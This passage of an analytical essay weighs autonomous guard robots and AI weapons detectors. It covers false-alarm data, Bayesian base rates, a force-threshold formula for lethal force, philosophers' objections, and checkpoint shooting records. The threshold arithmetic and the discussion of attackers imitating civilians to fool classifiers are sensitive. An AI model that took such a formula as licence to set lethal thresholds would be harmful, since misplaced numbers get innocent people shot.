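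False alarms are routine in AI weapons detection systems. Omnilert has sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. The neighbouring city of Baltimore uses a different product, Evolv, to scan students as they enter school. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30 percent of the 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert. Nearly all the alerts were for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. A school official suggested that the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons, but the figures would look the same if hardly any students had meant to bring one.

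Omnilert's software has also missed a gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a fellow student with a pistol, wounded another and then shot himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the system was running but no camera it was using had the pistol in view. A better algorithm would therefore not have detected it.

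After the students sued, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that might be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That policy is reasonable only if a person checks the image before any shot is fired.

### Why test accuracy may not hold at a real post

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on test images, and the result applies only to similar images. Anneken and colleagues ran a ship classifier on a photograph of a whaling boat with a harpoon on its bow. The classifier gave its highest score, 28 percent, to "training ship", which they treat as a mostly civilian type, and its second highest, 20 percent, to "military patrol boat". A map of the parts of the image that influenced the scores showed that the harpoon had raised the patrol boat score. They suggest that the training data probably included no whaling boats. Clothing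 or tools missing from the training images could cause the same mistake with people on land.

The ship classifier's low scores were at least a warning that a human should look, while the 90 percent rating in the Kenwood complaint gave no such warning. A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the alerts rated at 90 percent are correct. Developers can check this on test images, but the scores may no longer be calibrated for inputs unlike those images. Even a calibrated score for "gun" would not show what the person holding it wants to do.

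Distance and bad weather make intentions harder to judge. In the paper's last scenario, a vehicle with long-range cameras watches a city where a river separates friendly territory from a demilitarised zone. An AI assistant, which mostly assesses vehicles, reports to an operator in a chat window. When an enemy armoured vehicle leaves the zone and stops near a school, the assistant advises that the rules forbid attacking it there. It then detects movement around the vehicle but is too far away, and its images too coarse, to tell what is happening. It recommends sending a drone, which finds wounded soldiers, whom the law of war protects.

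In the scenario with the soldiers, the wounded and those preparing an attack look alike from far away, but a better sensor is available and there is time to use it. In the camp scenario, there is also time to use a closer camera, which shows the children clearly. A real post may have only one camera and a few seconds, perhaps in fog.

Real attacks are rare, so developers have few recordings for training or testing software. Volunteers can act as intruders, but someone who knows that nobody will shoot may not move like a frightened defector or a determined attacker. Real attackers may also try to avoid recognition, which few people in an ordinary test set do. The software may therefore be least accurate at recognising real attackers.

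Using the system may not reveal how accurate it is. When someone turns back after a warning, operators seldom learn whether it deterred an attacker or frightened a farmer. An operator who counts every retreat as a prevented attack will overestimate how well the machine works, and software trained on those records will learn to treat more farmers as attackers.

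## How likely an attack must be before force is chosen

### What an alert is worth when attackers are rare

When attackers are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly harmless people. In an invented example, 2 of every 1,000 people who approach a guard post are attackers, a base rate of 0.2 percent. The robot's software flags 95 percent of attackers and 2 percent of harmless people. For every 1,000 people, it therefore flags an average of 1.9 attackers (95 percent of 2) and about 20 harmless people (2 percent of 998). The probability that a flagged person is an attacker is 1.9 / 21.9, or about 8.7 percent.

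Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. The vertical bar means "given":

P(attacker | evidence) = P(evidence | attacker) × P(attacker) / [P(evidence | attacker) × P(attacker) + P(evidence | harmless) × P(harmless)]

With the alert as the evidence, this becomes:

(0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998) ≈ 0.087

The guard needs the chance that a person who triggers an alert is an attacker. This is easy to confuse with the 95 percent figure, which is the chance that an attacker triggers an alert.

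Now the robot calls out a warning and the person keeps coming. Suppose attackers ignore the warning 90 percent of the time and harmless people 15 percent of the time. The guard applies the rule again, with 8.7 percent in place of the base rate:

(0.90 × 0.087) / (0.90 × 0.087 + 0.15 × 0.913) ≈ 0.36

| Group, out of 1,000 people | Attackers | Harmless people | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
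| Everyone who approaches | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| Flagged | 1.9 | 20 | 8.7% |
| Flagged, then ignored the warning | 1.7 | 3 | 36% |

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is usually a guess. If 2 in 10,000 people were attackers, someone who set off the alert and ignored the warning would have about a 5 percent chance of being one. If 200 in 10,000 were, as might happen during an offensive, the chance would be about 85 percent. Velez-Green's presumption that anyone within range of the SGR-A1 is a combatant is a claim about the base rate in that one strip of land.

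### When two cues have the same cause

The 36 percent figure also depends on the assumption that flagged harmless people ignore the warning no more often than other harmless people. That may well be false. If the software flags people who walk steadily towards the post without looking up at it, it will pick out many who are deaf or lost in thought, and they are the people least likely to react to a loudspeaker.

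If 60 percent of the flagged harmless people ignored the warning, 12 of them would still be walking towards the gun instead of 3, and the probability that someone still approaching was an attacker would be only about 12 percent. A developer who wants to use both cues therefore has to measure how flagged harmless people respond to warnings. In this example, observing 200 such people means watching 10,000 people approach.

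### The force threshold

To decide whether 36 percent is enough, the guard needs to compare the harm from each mistake. Let p be the probability that the person is an attacker, H the loss if the guard shoots a harmless person, and A the loss if it fails to stop an attacker. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, because it does harm only if the person is harmless. Holding fire has an expected loss of p × A. Firing has the smaller expected loss when

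p × A > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging this gives the force threshold, the probability above which the guard should fire:

p* = H / (H + A)

Suppose an attacker would kill four people at the post and every life counts equally, so H = 1 and A = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20 percent. The guard would hold fire on a person who had only set off the alert, but would shoot someone who had also ignored the warning.

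Many people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one. If it is ten times as bad, H is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/14, or about 71 percent. The guard would then need another independent cue that is more than four times as common among attackers as among harmless people before it could fire. If only a machine is at risk, and its loss counts as a hundredth of a life, the threshold is 99 percent even when killing is given no extra weight. A less-lethal weapon would lower the threshold by making H smaller.

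In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) propose a similar rule for choosing targets. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, then compare the result with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. They split these probabilities into parts, including the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly and the chance that the shot kills. The chance that the shot kills is usually the same whether the person is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out and leaves the threshold formula above. The intended effect is worth less if the death would achieve little, for instance because a dozen other attackers are close behind.

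Schmitt and Schauss meant their formula as an aid to thought. They warn against applying it mechanically, because nobody can measure the value of an attack's effect exactly. But a robot that chooses force by itself has to apply any rule mechanically.

### Waiting, and when distance runs out

A person who has ignored the warning is still probably harmless, so the guard has good reason to look for more evidence before firing. Suppose he is about to pass under a lamp that will show for certain whether he is armed. The 20 percent threshold counts an attack as four lives lost and the shooting of a harmless person as one. Firing now therefore has an expected loss of 0.64 lives, because there is a 64 percent chance that he is harmless. Waiting does harm only if he is an attacker and strikes before he reaches the lamp. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the expected loss from waiting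 is 0.36 × 0.10 × 4, or about 0.15 lives. Waiting is the better choice as long as that chance is below about 44 percent.

Waiting for a look at the person is less useful when the look is less reliable. If the software would detect a weapon on 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of harmless people, the guard should wait only while the chance of an attacker striking first is below about a third. The guard has no reason to wait for the lamp if nothing it could reveal would change the decision.

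How quickly waiting becomes dangerous depends on the weapon. Suppose a bomb would kill people at the post from 30 metres away and the person is now at 100 metres. If he walks at 1.5 metres a second, he needs about 47 seconds to reach that distance, which is enough time for several more warnings. If he runs at 6 metres a second, he needs about 12. Waiting adds almost no danger for most of that time, then suddenly becomes very dangerous. An attacker with a rifle is dangerous from the start, although he has to raise it before he can shoot. Moving the outer fence further from the post gives the guard more time against bombs, and that may prevent more mistaken shootings than better software would.

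The law professor Adil Haque would require more waiting than the formula does. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that soldiers must either take the risks needed to become sufficiently certain or hold their fire. Even once they are certain enough, he would have them take further precautions unless these raise the danger to soldiers substantially more than they reduce the danger to civilians. The formula counts lives at the post and lives outside it equally while the guard waits, but Haque would have the people at the post accept somewhat more than an equal share of the risk.

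### Attackers who learn the rule

The detection rates in the example apply to attackers who don't know what the guard is looking for. Attackers can find out by watching whom it lets through, and can then dress and walk like the local farmers. Suppose the software now flags only 40 percent of them. The probability that a flagged person is an attacker falls from 8.7 to 3.9 percent, while the probability for an unflagged person rises twelvefold, but only to about 1 in 800. If attackers also learn to stop when challenged, so that they ignore the warning no more often than anyone else, ignoring it is no longer evidence that someone is an attacker.

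Imitation thus makes attackers harder to recognise and casts more suspicion on real civilians. A commander who has just lost soldiers to an attacker dressed as a farmer will be tempted to lower the threshold or to flag more kinds of behaviour, and most of the additional people shot would be real farmers. According to Schmitt and Schauss, weaker armed groups have learned that blending in with civilians makes them harder to target, especially when their enemy is committed to obeying the law. The tactic may also work better against robots than against human sentries, because robots with the same software follow the same rule, so what attackers learn at one post will help them at the next.

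Some cues are harder to fake. If the guard orders the person to put down whatever he is carrying and step away from it, an attacker who obeys gives up at least the weapon in his hands. A farmer loses only a little time by obeying, but he can obey only if he understands the order.

### Can a guard trade rights by expected loss?

The 20 percent threshold saves more lives than it takes. For every 1,000 people who approach, the guard kills 3 harmless people and stops 1.7 attackers, who would have killed about 7 people in total. But nearly two-thirds of the people the guard shoots are harmless people who failed to respond to a loudspeaker.

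Haque objects to this kind of reasoning, which he calls the Balancing Approach. He argues that it would allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The formula does allow this when the feared attack is large enough. If the attack would kill 241 people, as the Beirut bombing did, the threshold for force is about 4 percent, even when killing an innocent person counts ten times as much as failing to save one. The guard would then shoot every person the software flagged, without waiting to see how they responded to a warning.

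Haque instead proposes a minimum level of certainty. A soldier may not intentionally kill anyone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the certainty he needs still varies with the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss summarise Haque's example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If he thinks they are about to attack a similar number of people, he needs only reasonable confidence, and if many more people are in danger, reasonable belief is enough.

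*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces belief with the preponderance of the evidence, which normally means more likely than not. The person at 36 percent falls below that standard. The reply also argues that a guard who has met the standard should not give extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die, because that would count the difference twice. On that view, a guard protecting four people could apparently fire when an attack is just over 50 percent likely, whereas the formula with the tenfold weight requires 71 percent.

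Like Haque, the philosopher Seth Lazar is a deontologist, someone who holds that an act such as killing an innocent person can be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. But Lazar doubts that special probability thresholds are the way to protect people's rights. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) argues that a standard for killing modelled on proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles, and that deontologists would do better to adapt decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

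One of his reasons is that the effect of a threshold can depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities (Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, makes the point with a firefighter and the weather). A guard might have a rule to ignore any possibility less likely than 20 percent. The chance that the figure is harmless is 64 percent, but it might consist of 15 percent for a farmer, 15 for a defector, 12 for a deaf person, 12 for a returning soldier and 10 for a child. The guard could ignore each of these and conclude that the figure must be an attacker. This problem is serious for rules about ignoring unlikely possibilities. It is less serious for Haque's floor, which concerns only whether the person is a combatant and so leaves no choice about how to divide up the possibilities.

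A different objection to the formula is that a person's right to life and the safety of a post can't be measured on a common scale. Lazar replies that if two things are incomparable, then even a tiny chance of one is incomparable with the other. Posting any armed guard creates a small risk that an innocent person will be killed. If nobody could compare that risk with the protection the guard provides, nobody could rationally decide whether to post one.

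Lazar prefers to put the moral considerations into the values. In his view, killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows that person less respect. He defends this claim in a separate paper, where he applies it to intentional killing and distinguishes it from a claim about how much blame the killer deserves.

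If he is right, H rises as the guard becomes less sure that the person is an attacker. Suppose that H is 1 when the guard was almost certain it was shooting an attacker and rises steadily to 10 when it was almost certain it was shooting a harmless person. With four people at risk, these invented weights give a threshold of about 56 percent, so the guard would not shoot the person who is 36 percent likely to be an attacker. A view based on rights can therefore use the formula and still avoid the result Haque complains of, at least at an ordinary post. But with 241 people at risk, the same weights again give a threshold of about 4 percent. Someone who thinks it wrong to shoot a probably harmless person even when 241 people are at risk needs either far heavier weights or a floor like Haque's.

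Lazar also rejects two parts of ordinary decision theory. The first is that a policy is justified if it gives the best results in the long run, which is the argument for the 20 percent threshold. The farmer killed at the wire does not benefit from good average results. The second is that people must always choose the option with the best expected result. A sentry alone at his post may hold fire at his own risk even when the formula favours shooting, so passing the threshold would at most permit him to fire.

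The usual reply to objections based on rights is that every guard applies some threshold, stated or not. A sentry with four comrades behind him who holds fire when the chance of an attack is 36 percent is acting as if killing a harmless person were at least 2.3 times as bad as failing to save one, even if he has never thought about it. Haque's floor is a threshold too. The reply is correct, but it does not show that the threshold should be based on expected losses. The sentry may have held fire because he thought he had no right to shoot.

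The question is more pressing for machines because engineers build them on probability and decision theory. Lazar warns that if philosophers don't develop a deontological version of decision theory, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", meaning they will judge acts only by their outcomes.

### Who may set the numbers

Armed forces have so far expressed the required certainty in words, and Schmitt and Schauss collect several examples. The British manual on the law of war gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 White House policy on strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Brehm (2019) notes in *Targeting people* that the law of war treats a person whose status is in doubt as protected. The diplomats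 who wrote that rule in the 1970s did not settle how much doubt it takes. Soldiers can work with such phrases, but software needs a number or training that produces one.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Schmitt expected human operators to program how much doubt would make a weapon hold its fire. They could allow more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area, but allowing an unreasonable amount would make the weapon's attacks indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Adjusting for a hot battlefield risks counting the same danger twice, because when attackers become more common, the probability that each approaching person is an attacker already rises. Lowering the probability required for force as well makes sense only if each missed attack would also do more harm.

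The calculation needs three kinds of number, and different people are qualified to supply them. Testers can measure how often the software flags attackers and how often it flags harmless people. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that a single score cannot express a weapon's reliability, so testers have to measure these rates in each setting. The local commander probably has the best estimate of the base rate. H and A are moral judgments, on which engineers have no special authority and philosophers have little more. Lazar himself thinks it would be hubristic of philosophers to claim more than a small part in designing real decision procedures.

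A legislature or defence ministry could set H and A in public and leave the base rate to the commander, but that would give the commander more power than it seems to. In the example, changing the base rate from 2 in 10,000 to 20 in 1,000 raised the probability that the same silent figure was an attacker from 5 percent to 85 percent, crossing nearly any threshold a legislature might choose. A commander who wanted more freedom to use force could report that there were more attackers in the area. Requiring him to record each estimate and his reasons would at least let investigators check it after a shooting.

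Everyone who might set these numbers, whether a commander or a legislature, answers for the soldiers at the post, while the farmer and the defector have no say in how the formula values their lives. A partial remedy is to require the side that wants the weapon to justify it. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons on consequentialist grounds, puts the burden on the state to show that the machine compares well enough with human soldiers. For a guard robot, the state would need error rates from conditions like those at the post and a defensible estimate of how many of the people who approach are attackers. It could publish the values of H and A without helping anyone imitate a farmer, as long as it kept the cues secret.

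## Human guards' mistakes and a guard with no life to lose

Supporters of guard robots often say that a machine only has to be better than a human guard. The performance of human guards is partly documented. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys had to decide within seconds whether an approaching vehicle held a suicide bomber, and the armed forces and outside researchers counted many of the outcomes of these decisions.

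### Checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan

On 6 September 2008 a pickup truck drove towards an American convoy in north-west Iraq without slowing down. The soldiers followed an escalation of force, the ordered steps from warning to lethal fire. They shouted, waved and showed their weapons, then fired warning shots. The driver, an elderly man with cataracts, apparently noticed no warning until the shots. He then tried to stop, but his brakes were poor, and the soldiers killed him. His eyesight and his brakes had made him look hostile at every step.

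The case comes from secret American military logs, which reporters read by hand for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011). The logs record 13,963 such incidents from 2004 to 2009, most of which ended harmlessly. In the others 832 people died: 681 civilians, 120 insurgents, and some Iraqi soldiers and police. About one in seven of the civilians and insurgents killed was an insurgent. The soldiers' decisions were probably right somewhat more often than that, because a single wrong decision about a car could kill a whole family. In Ramadi in June 2005, marines fired at the front grille of a car that had ignored their hand signals, and then at its driver. They killed seven of the eleven civilians inside. When they opened fire, the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at 40 to 45 miles an hour, so it would have reached them in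 a little over five seconds.

A military intelligence source gave the Reuters journalist Alastair Macdonald a still lower figure, saying that fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 4,000 incidents in 2005 involved a real threat. Macdonald (2006) could not confirm the figure, which includes incidents in which nobody fired.

The record was worse in Afghanistan. In early 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces there, told his troops in an online question session, "We've shot an amazing number of people," and said that to his knowledge none had proved to be a real threat. He was talking about escalation-of-force incidents during his nine months in command in which soldiers had hurt someone, according to the fuller transcript in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*. No vehicle in those cases had contained a bomb or weapons, and many had contained families. *Tighter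 Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) cites military statistics showing at least 30 Afghans killed in 95 such shootings since the previous June.

| Place and period | Incidents | Civilians killed | Real threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2004–2009 (Bureau of Investigative Journalism) | 13,963 | 681 | 120 insurgents killed |
| Iraq, 2005 (Macdonald) | About 4,000, unconfirmed | About 350 | Under 2 percent of incidents, unconfirmed |
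| Afghanistan, June 2009 to March 2010 (Oppel) | 95 shootings | At least 30 | None |

These figures show how often the people soldiers shot were harmless, but not how many attackers the soldiers deterred or how many harmless drivers they correctly let through. Some of the shootings were right. In March 2006 a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that was heading for a control point and turned out to be full of explosives. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second most senior American commander in Iraq, said many people would have died if the gunner had not reacted, according to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006).

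The records also depend heavily on what the shooters reported. A soldier named Romero told NPR (2006) that he shot an Iraqi driver named Salihee in the head at 25 to 30 metres, after a warning shot failed to make Salihee brake. But an ice-seller on the corner said the first shot killed Salihee. A video recorder like the SGR-A1's would help settle such disputes.

### Why the soldiers got it wrong

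Fear caused some of the mistakes. Chiarelli mentioned the split-second timing and the way extreme stress distorts vision. But many began before anyone had reason to be afraid. The US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) examined 43 reported incidents in Afghanistan from January to May 2010. In only four did someone show clear hostile intent at the start, for instance by throwing rocks. In the other 39, the troops were using warnings and force to find out whether the person was hostile, and 34 of those incidents left civilians dead or wounded. The study found that soldiers had shot people for not doing what the soldiers expected, and that in a number of cases those people did not know what they were supposed to do.

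One group of soldiers wanted to cross a road and signalled to a vehicle to stop. When it kept going, they escalated until they had hurt a civilian. They could have let the vehicle pass and then crossed.

A poorly prepared checkpoint can cause the same kind of mistake. In March 2005 American soldiers in Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage to the airport. Human Rights Watch (2005) noted that, according to the army's investigation, the unit had never been trained to run that type of checkpoint and had put up no signs telling drivers to slow down. A robot with no fear for its life would still have faced a fast-moving car at a checkpoint without those signs.

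Laboratory experiments separate danger from the other causes of mistakes, because the players are safe and the experimenter knows who is armed. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologist Joshua Correll and three colleagues had people play a video game showing Black and white men who held either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Players had less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When given less time, they also mistakenly shot more of the unarmed Black men than of the unarmed white men. Correll later tested police officers, who showed a similar bias in speed but much less in their final decisions, which suggests that training helps. A 2015 meta-analysis by Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled dozens of these experiments and found small racial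 differences in speed and in readiness to shoot.

Haste and stereotypes were enough to cause errors in these experiments, where players had no reason to fear for their lives. A machine would be less affected by haste, but it could learn the stereotypes if its developers trained it on human decisions. The experiments are a poor guide to how often real guards make mistakes, because half the men in a typical game are armed and players cannot ask for more time.

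### How much better the same army became

In 2005 American soldiers in Iraq killed about seven civilians a week in escalation-of-force incidents, according to the military briefing that Macdonald reported. By January 2006 the figure was four a week, and by June it was one. Chiarelli had ordered his commanders to investigate every serious casualty. The army was also training its troops better, giving them lasers to attract drivers' attention, and telling Iraqis how to behave near convoys. Chiarelli also suggested that soldiers count the people in a car, because suicide bombers nearly always drove alone.

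It is unclear which change helped most, and some of the improvement may come from better reporting of harmless incidents or from Iraqis learning to keep away. But the improvement seems to have largely lasted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted another 320 civilian deaths from May 2006 to the end of 2009, or between one and two a week.

Afghanistan shows less progress. McChrystal's 2009 orders to limit civilian deaths helped reduce deaths from airstrikes, but the checkpoint shootings continued. The UN figures in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) put civilian deaths from "force protection" incidents, which include checkpoint and convoy shootings, at 41 in 2008 and at 36, 45, 38, 14 and 31 in the next five years. Part of the reason is that soldiers in Afghanistan had to relearn what soldiers in Iraq already knew. Joint and Coalition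 Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by the American Joint Staff's own analysts, says the lessons from Iraq about these incidents did not appear to reach Afghanistan.

Guard robots might have an advantage here, because a software update can spread a lesson to every post overnight, though it can spread a mistake just as fast.

The same paper found that the wider effort to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan did not appear to make operations less effective or increase casualties among friendly forces. The data were limited and covered far more than checkpoints, but they suggest that soldiers had been shooting more than their own safety required.

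"Better than a human" is therefore a vague standard. A robot that killed three Iraqi civilians a week would have been much better than the soldiers of 2005 but much worse than those of June 2006. A fair test would compare the robot with trained soldiers at a well-marked post, equipped with the same cameras and lasers, and would also count the attackers each let through.

### Arkin's case for a more restrained machine

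The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, which he wrote with Ulam and Wagner, restates his hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually act more humanely than human fighters. The central argument is that a soldier who waits to be sure may die, while a robot may only be damaged. The robot can therefore hold its fire when uncertain, move to get a better view, or even let the other person shoot first, which would show hostile intent. It also does not panic or seek revenge for dead friends.

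There is evidence that anger and contempt affect how soldiers treat civilians. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A machine would not beat a farmer at a checkpoint out of frustration. However, mistreatment is a different problem from mistaken shootings, so these figures don't show how many of the checkpoint deaths a calmer guard would have prevented.

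Arkin's argument also requires the robot to be good at telling attackers from harmless people. Arkin and colleagues conceded that machines could not yet do this accurately in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass humans eventually. Waiting helps only if it provides useful information. At Ramadi, a gun with nobody near it could have used all five seconds to detect whether the car would brake. Watching a silent figure in the fog for five more seconds would have provided much less information.

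The premise that the robot has nothing to protect is often false. A robot at the gate of a barracks, for example, protects the people asleep inside. If it lets an approaching person come close enough for it to be certain whether he is a bomber, it risks their lives. Arkin's argument is strongest where the robot stands far enough forward that an explosion would destroy only the robot.

A commander may still be unwilling to lose a guard robot, because it is expensive and disabling it leaves a gap in the line. If word spread that the robots never defended themselves, anyone with a hammer could disable one. The commander would then want a robot that shoots people who approach it, which removes the advantage Arkin describes, that a robot need not shoot to protect itself. He could instead protect it with armour, a second fence, or another robot that covers the first. Whether he does so depends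 on how he weighs a stranger's life against the cost.

Fear can still affect a robot's decisions through the people who program it. A developer or commander has reason to dread that their robot will let through the next Beirut bomber, and will be tempted to set the force threshold low, much as Omnilert, the maker of the school gun detector, chose to flag anything that might be a firearm. The fear of killing a farmer is a reason to set it higher, but usually a weaker one, because the farmer's family has less influence over the army than the soldiers' families do. Unlike a frightened sentry's mistake on one night at one post, a mistake in the programming is present at every post until someone corrects it.

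This shows that the patience comes from having nobody within the attacker's reach. That does not refute Arkin, but a robot that chooses its own targets is only one way to do this. A soldier who fires a gun by remote control is just as safe, so Sentry Tech's operators can wait as long as a robot could, unless the people they are protecting are in danger. Armour has a similar effect. In Kandahar, a car came out of a side street straight at a military convoy. The soldiers saw that the driver was arguing with his wife and had not noticed them. One called out "brace for impact!", and they let the car hit them.

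### Guards who may shoot and don't

Those soldiers in Kandahar could probably have justified shooting. Their restraint depended on recognising a marital quarrel, which few engineers would think to include in a threat classifier. Such cases are hard to count. According to the US Department of Defense study, official reports were commonly required to cover only bad news, and commanders expected restraint, so they rarely rewarded it. The statistics on human guards therefore record their mistakes much more fully than their good judgment, which makes machines look better by comparison than they should.

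Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies autonomous weapons, gives the best-known example in his book *Army of None* (2018). He was with a small team hidden on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came by with some goats. She walked slowly around the soldiers, looking at them, and they later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre writes that the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, because she was scouting for the enemy. No one suggested it, even when the soldiers later discussed what to do if something similar happened again. He argues that a robot programmed to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

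Engineers could add a rule that the robot must never shoot a child, which would have saved the girl. The rule would also encourage the Taliban to use more children as scouts, though human restraint does the same once an enemy notices it. The harder problem is thinking of each exception beforehand, and nobody had told Scharre's team what to do about a five-year-old with a radio.

The example is also limited because it shows soldiers at their best, and the same army killed the man with cataracts. The girl posed a different kind of threat from someone walking up to a post with a bomb, since the soldiers could respond to her by moving. Still, the story illustrates that the law sets a limit on killing and that decent soldiers often stop well short of it. A robot that only obeyed the law could be more lawful than soldiers are on average and still kill people they would have spared.

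### Killing a harmless person by reasonable mistake

Suppose a sentry has warned and waited as he should, and the evidence points to an attack. He fires and kills a man who turns out to be a farmer. Philosophers of self-defence disagree about whether he acted permissibly, did something wrong but has an excuse, or did everything he should have and still wronged the farmer.

The argument that the guard acted permissibly starts from the fact that self-defence always involves a prediction, because a defender has to act before the attack succeeds and can never be certain that it would have. A rule that allowed him to shoot only real attackers would be useless, because he could not tell whether he was obeying it. He can follow a rule that tells him to act on good evidence.

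A case in Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) makes this hard to accept as the whole truth. A man's car breaks down on a stormy night and he knocks at the nearest house for help. He is the identical twin of an escaped murderer, and the householder, who has heard warnings about the murderer, reasonably mistakes him for the killer and attacks. The twin has done nothing to lose his right to life, so he may surely fight back, which would be odd if the attack were fully justified. McMahan thinks the householder deserves little or no blame because his belief was reasonable, but that the twin keeps all his rights. The farmer is in the twin's position, so his family is owed an apology and compensation even if the sentry did everything right.

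Kimberly Ferzan holds that a person becomes liable to defensive force through culpable aggression. On this view, a man who waves a replica gun at a sentry to frighten him has a much weaker complaint about being shot than a farmer carrying a hoe, even if the sentry has the same evidence in both cases.

Any rule about when to shoot will lead to mistakes, and Renée Bolinger asks who should bear the harm. A rule that lets people shoot whenever they reasonably believe they are in danger mostly harms people who happen to look threatening. Correll's experiments suggest that in the United States these would disproportionately be Black men. In Afghanistan they were people who drove fast or dug in their fields at night, when it is cooler. Bolinger argues that a fair rule should rely on signals that people can control and can be expected to understand. Many of the Afghans whom soldiers shot did not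 know the signals the soldiers relied on.

These views can be partly combined, because blame, permission and what is owed to the victim are separate matters. But the human sentry has something in his favour on all of them. He was afraid for his life and had seconds to decide, and most people think someone in danger may give his own survival some extra weight. Fear may excuse him even when his judgment was not quite reasonable.

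A human guard who shoots someone by mistake may be excused because he was afraid and put his own life first. A robot can't be excused on those grounds, because it has no life to protect and feels no fear. The people who chose its threshold for firing may have been afraid, but they chose it at a desk with time to consult others, so they can't claim that they panicked. If the robot kills a farmer, its owners can defend the shot only by showing that the evidence would have justified the same shot by someone who was in no danger.

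### What a robot may defend

A person who is in no danger may still use force to save someone else, and a robot could act on the same ground. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) studied this idea for ordinary robots, such as cleaners and care robots, that witness an attack. They define robot self-defence as force to protect a person in the robot's care from an immediate physical threat when safe retreat is not possible. They exclude cases in which a robot defends only itself, since it can be repaired or replaced. People they surveyed in Japan and the United States accepted the idea, with some differences between the two countries. The main scenario is much easier than a guard's because the robot can see the attacker and the victim struggling, so the survey offers little evidence about whether people would accept a robot that shoots someone who might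 be about to attack.

The definition is nonetheless a useful test for a guard robot. A robot at the barracks gate has people to protect, and the threat to them becomes immediate as a bomber comes within range. Whether they can retreat depends on how quickly an alarm could get them into a shelter. If that would take 20 seconds and the bomber is still 47 seconds away, the robot should sound the alarm before any decision to shoot, because everyone may then be safe in the shelter. At the rebuilt South Korean guard post, where no soldiers will live in peacetime, a robot would often fail the first part of the test because no one would be there to protect. A gun that fired there would be protecting equipment, a piece of ground, or people further back.

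Military rules allow more than this. The American standing rules of engagement from 2005, as quoted in the US Department of Defense study, define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against the United States, its forces, or other designated persons or property. The definition also covers the threat of force to impede the forces' mission or duties, and it does not require a human life to be at risk. It does not mention unmanned systems, but a commander could apparently defend a robot by having it designated as property, or by arguing that destroying it would impede the mission. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises this as dangerously broad and notes that NATO's rules were narrower.

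Soldiers have long used force to protect equipment, sometimes with good reason. Defending a radar can indirectly protect people, because missiles may get through and kill them if it stops working. The same can be true of a guard robot when attackers are waiting to enter through the gap its loss would leave. But the more steps there are between the loss of the machine and anyone's death, the more chances there are to prevent that death without shooting, such as by closing an inner gate or sending a patrol. If there is still time for these measures, the robot is killing only to protect itself, which even the threshold formula allows only when an attack is almost certain.

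Writing about the Calipari shooting, Human Rights Watch said that soldiers should not transfer the risks of running a checkpoint to civilians. This is hard for soldiers, because they may have to take those risks themselves. An army that uses a robot can often move the risk to the machine instead, but it wastes that advantage if it programs the robot to shoot as early as a frightened soldier would.

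## Warnings, surrender and incapacitating without killing

### What each step costs and reveals

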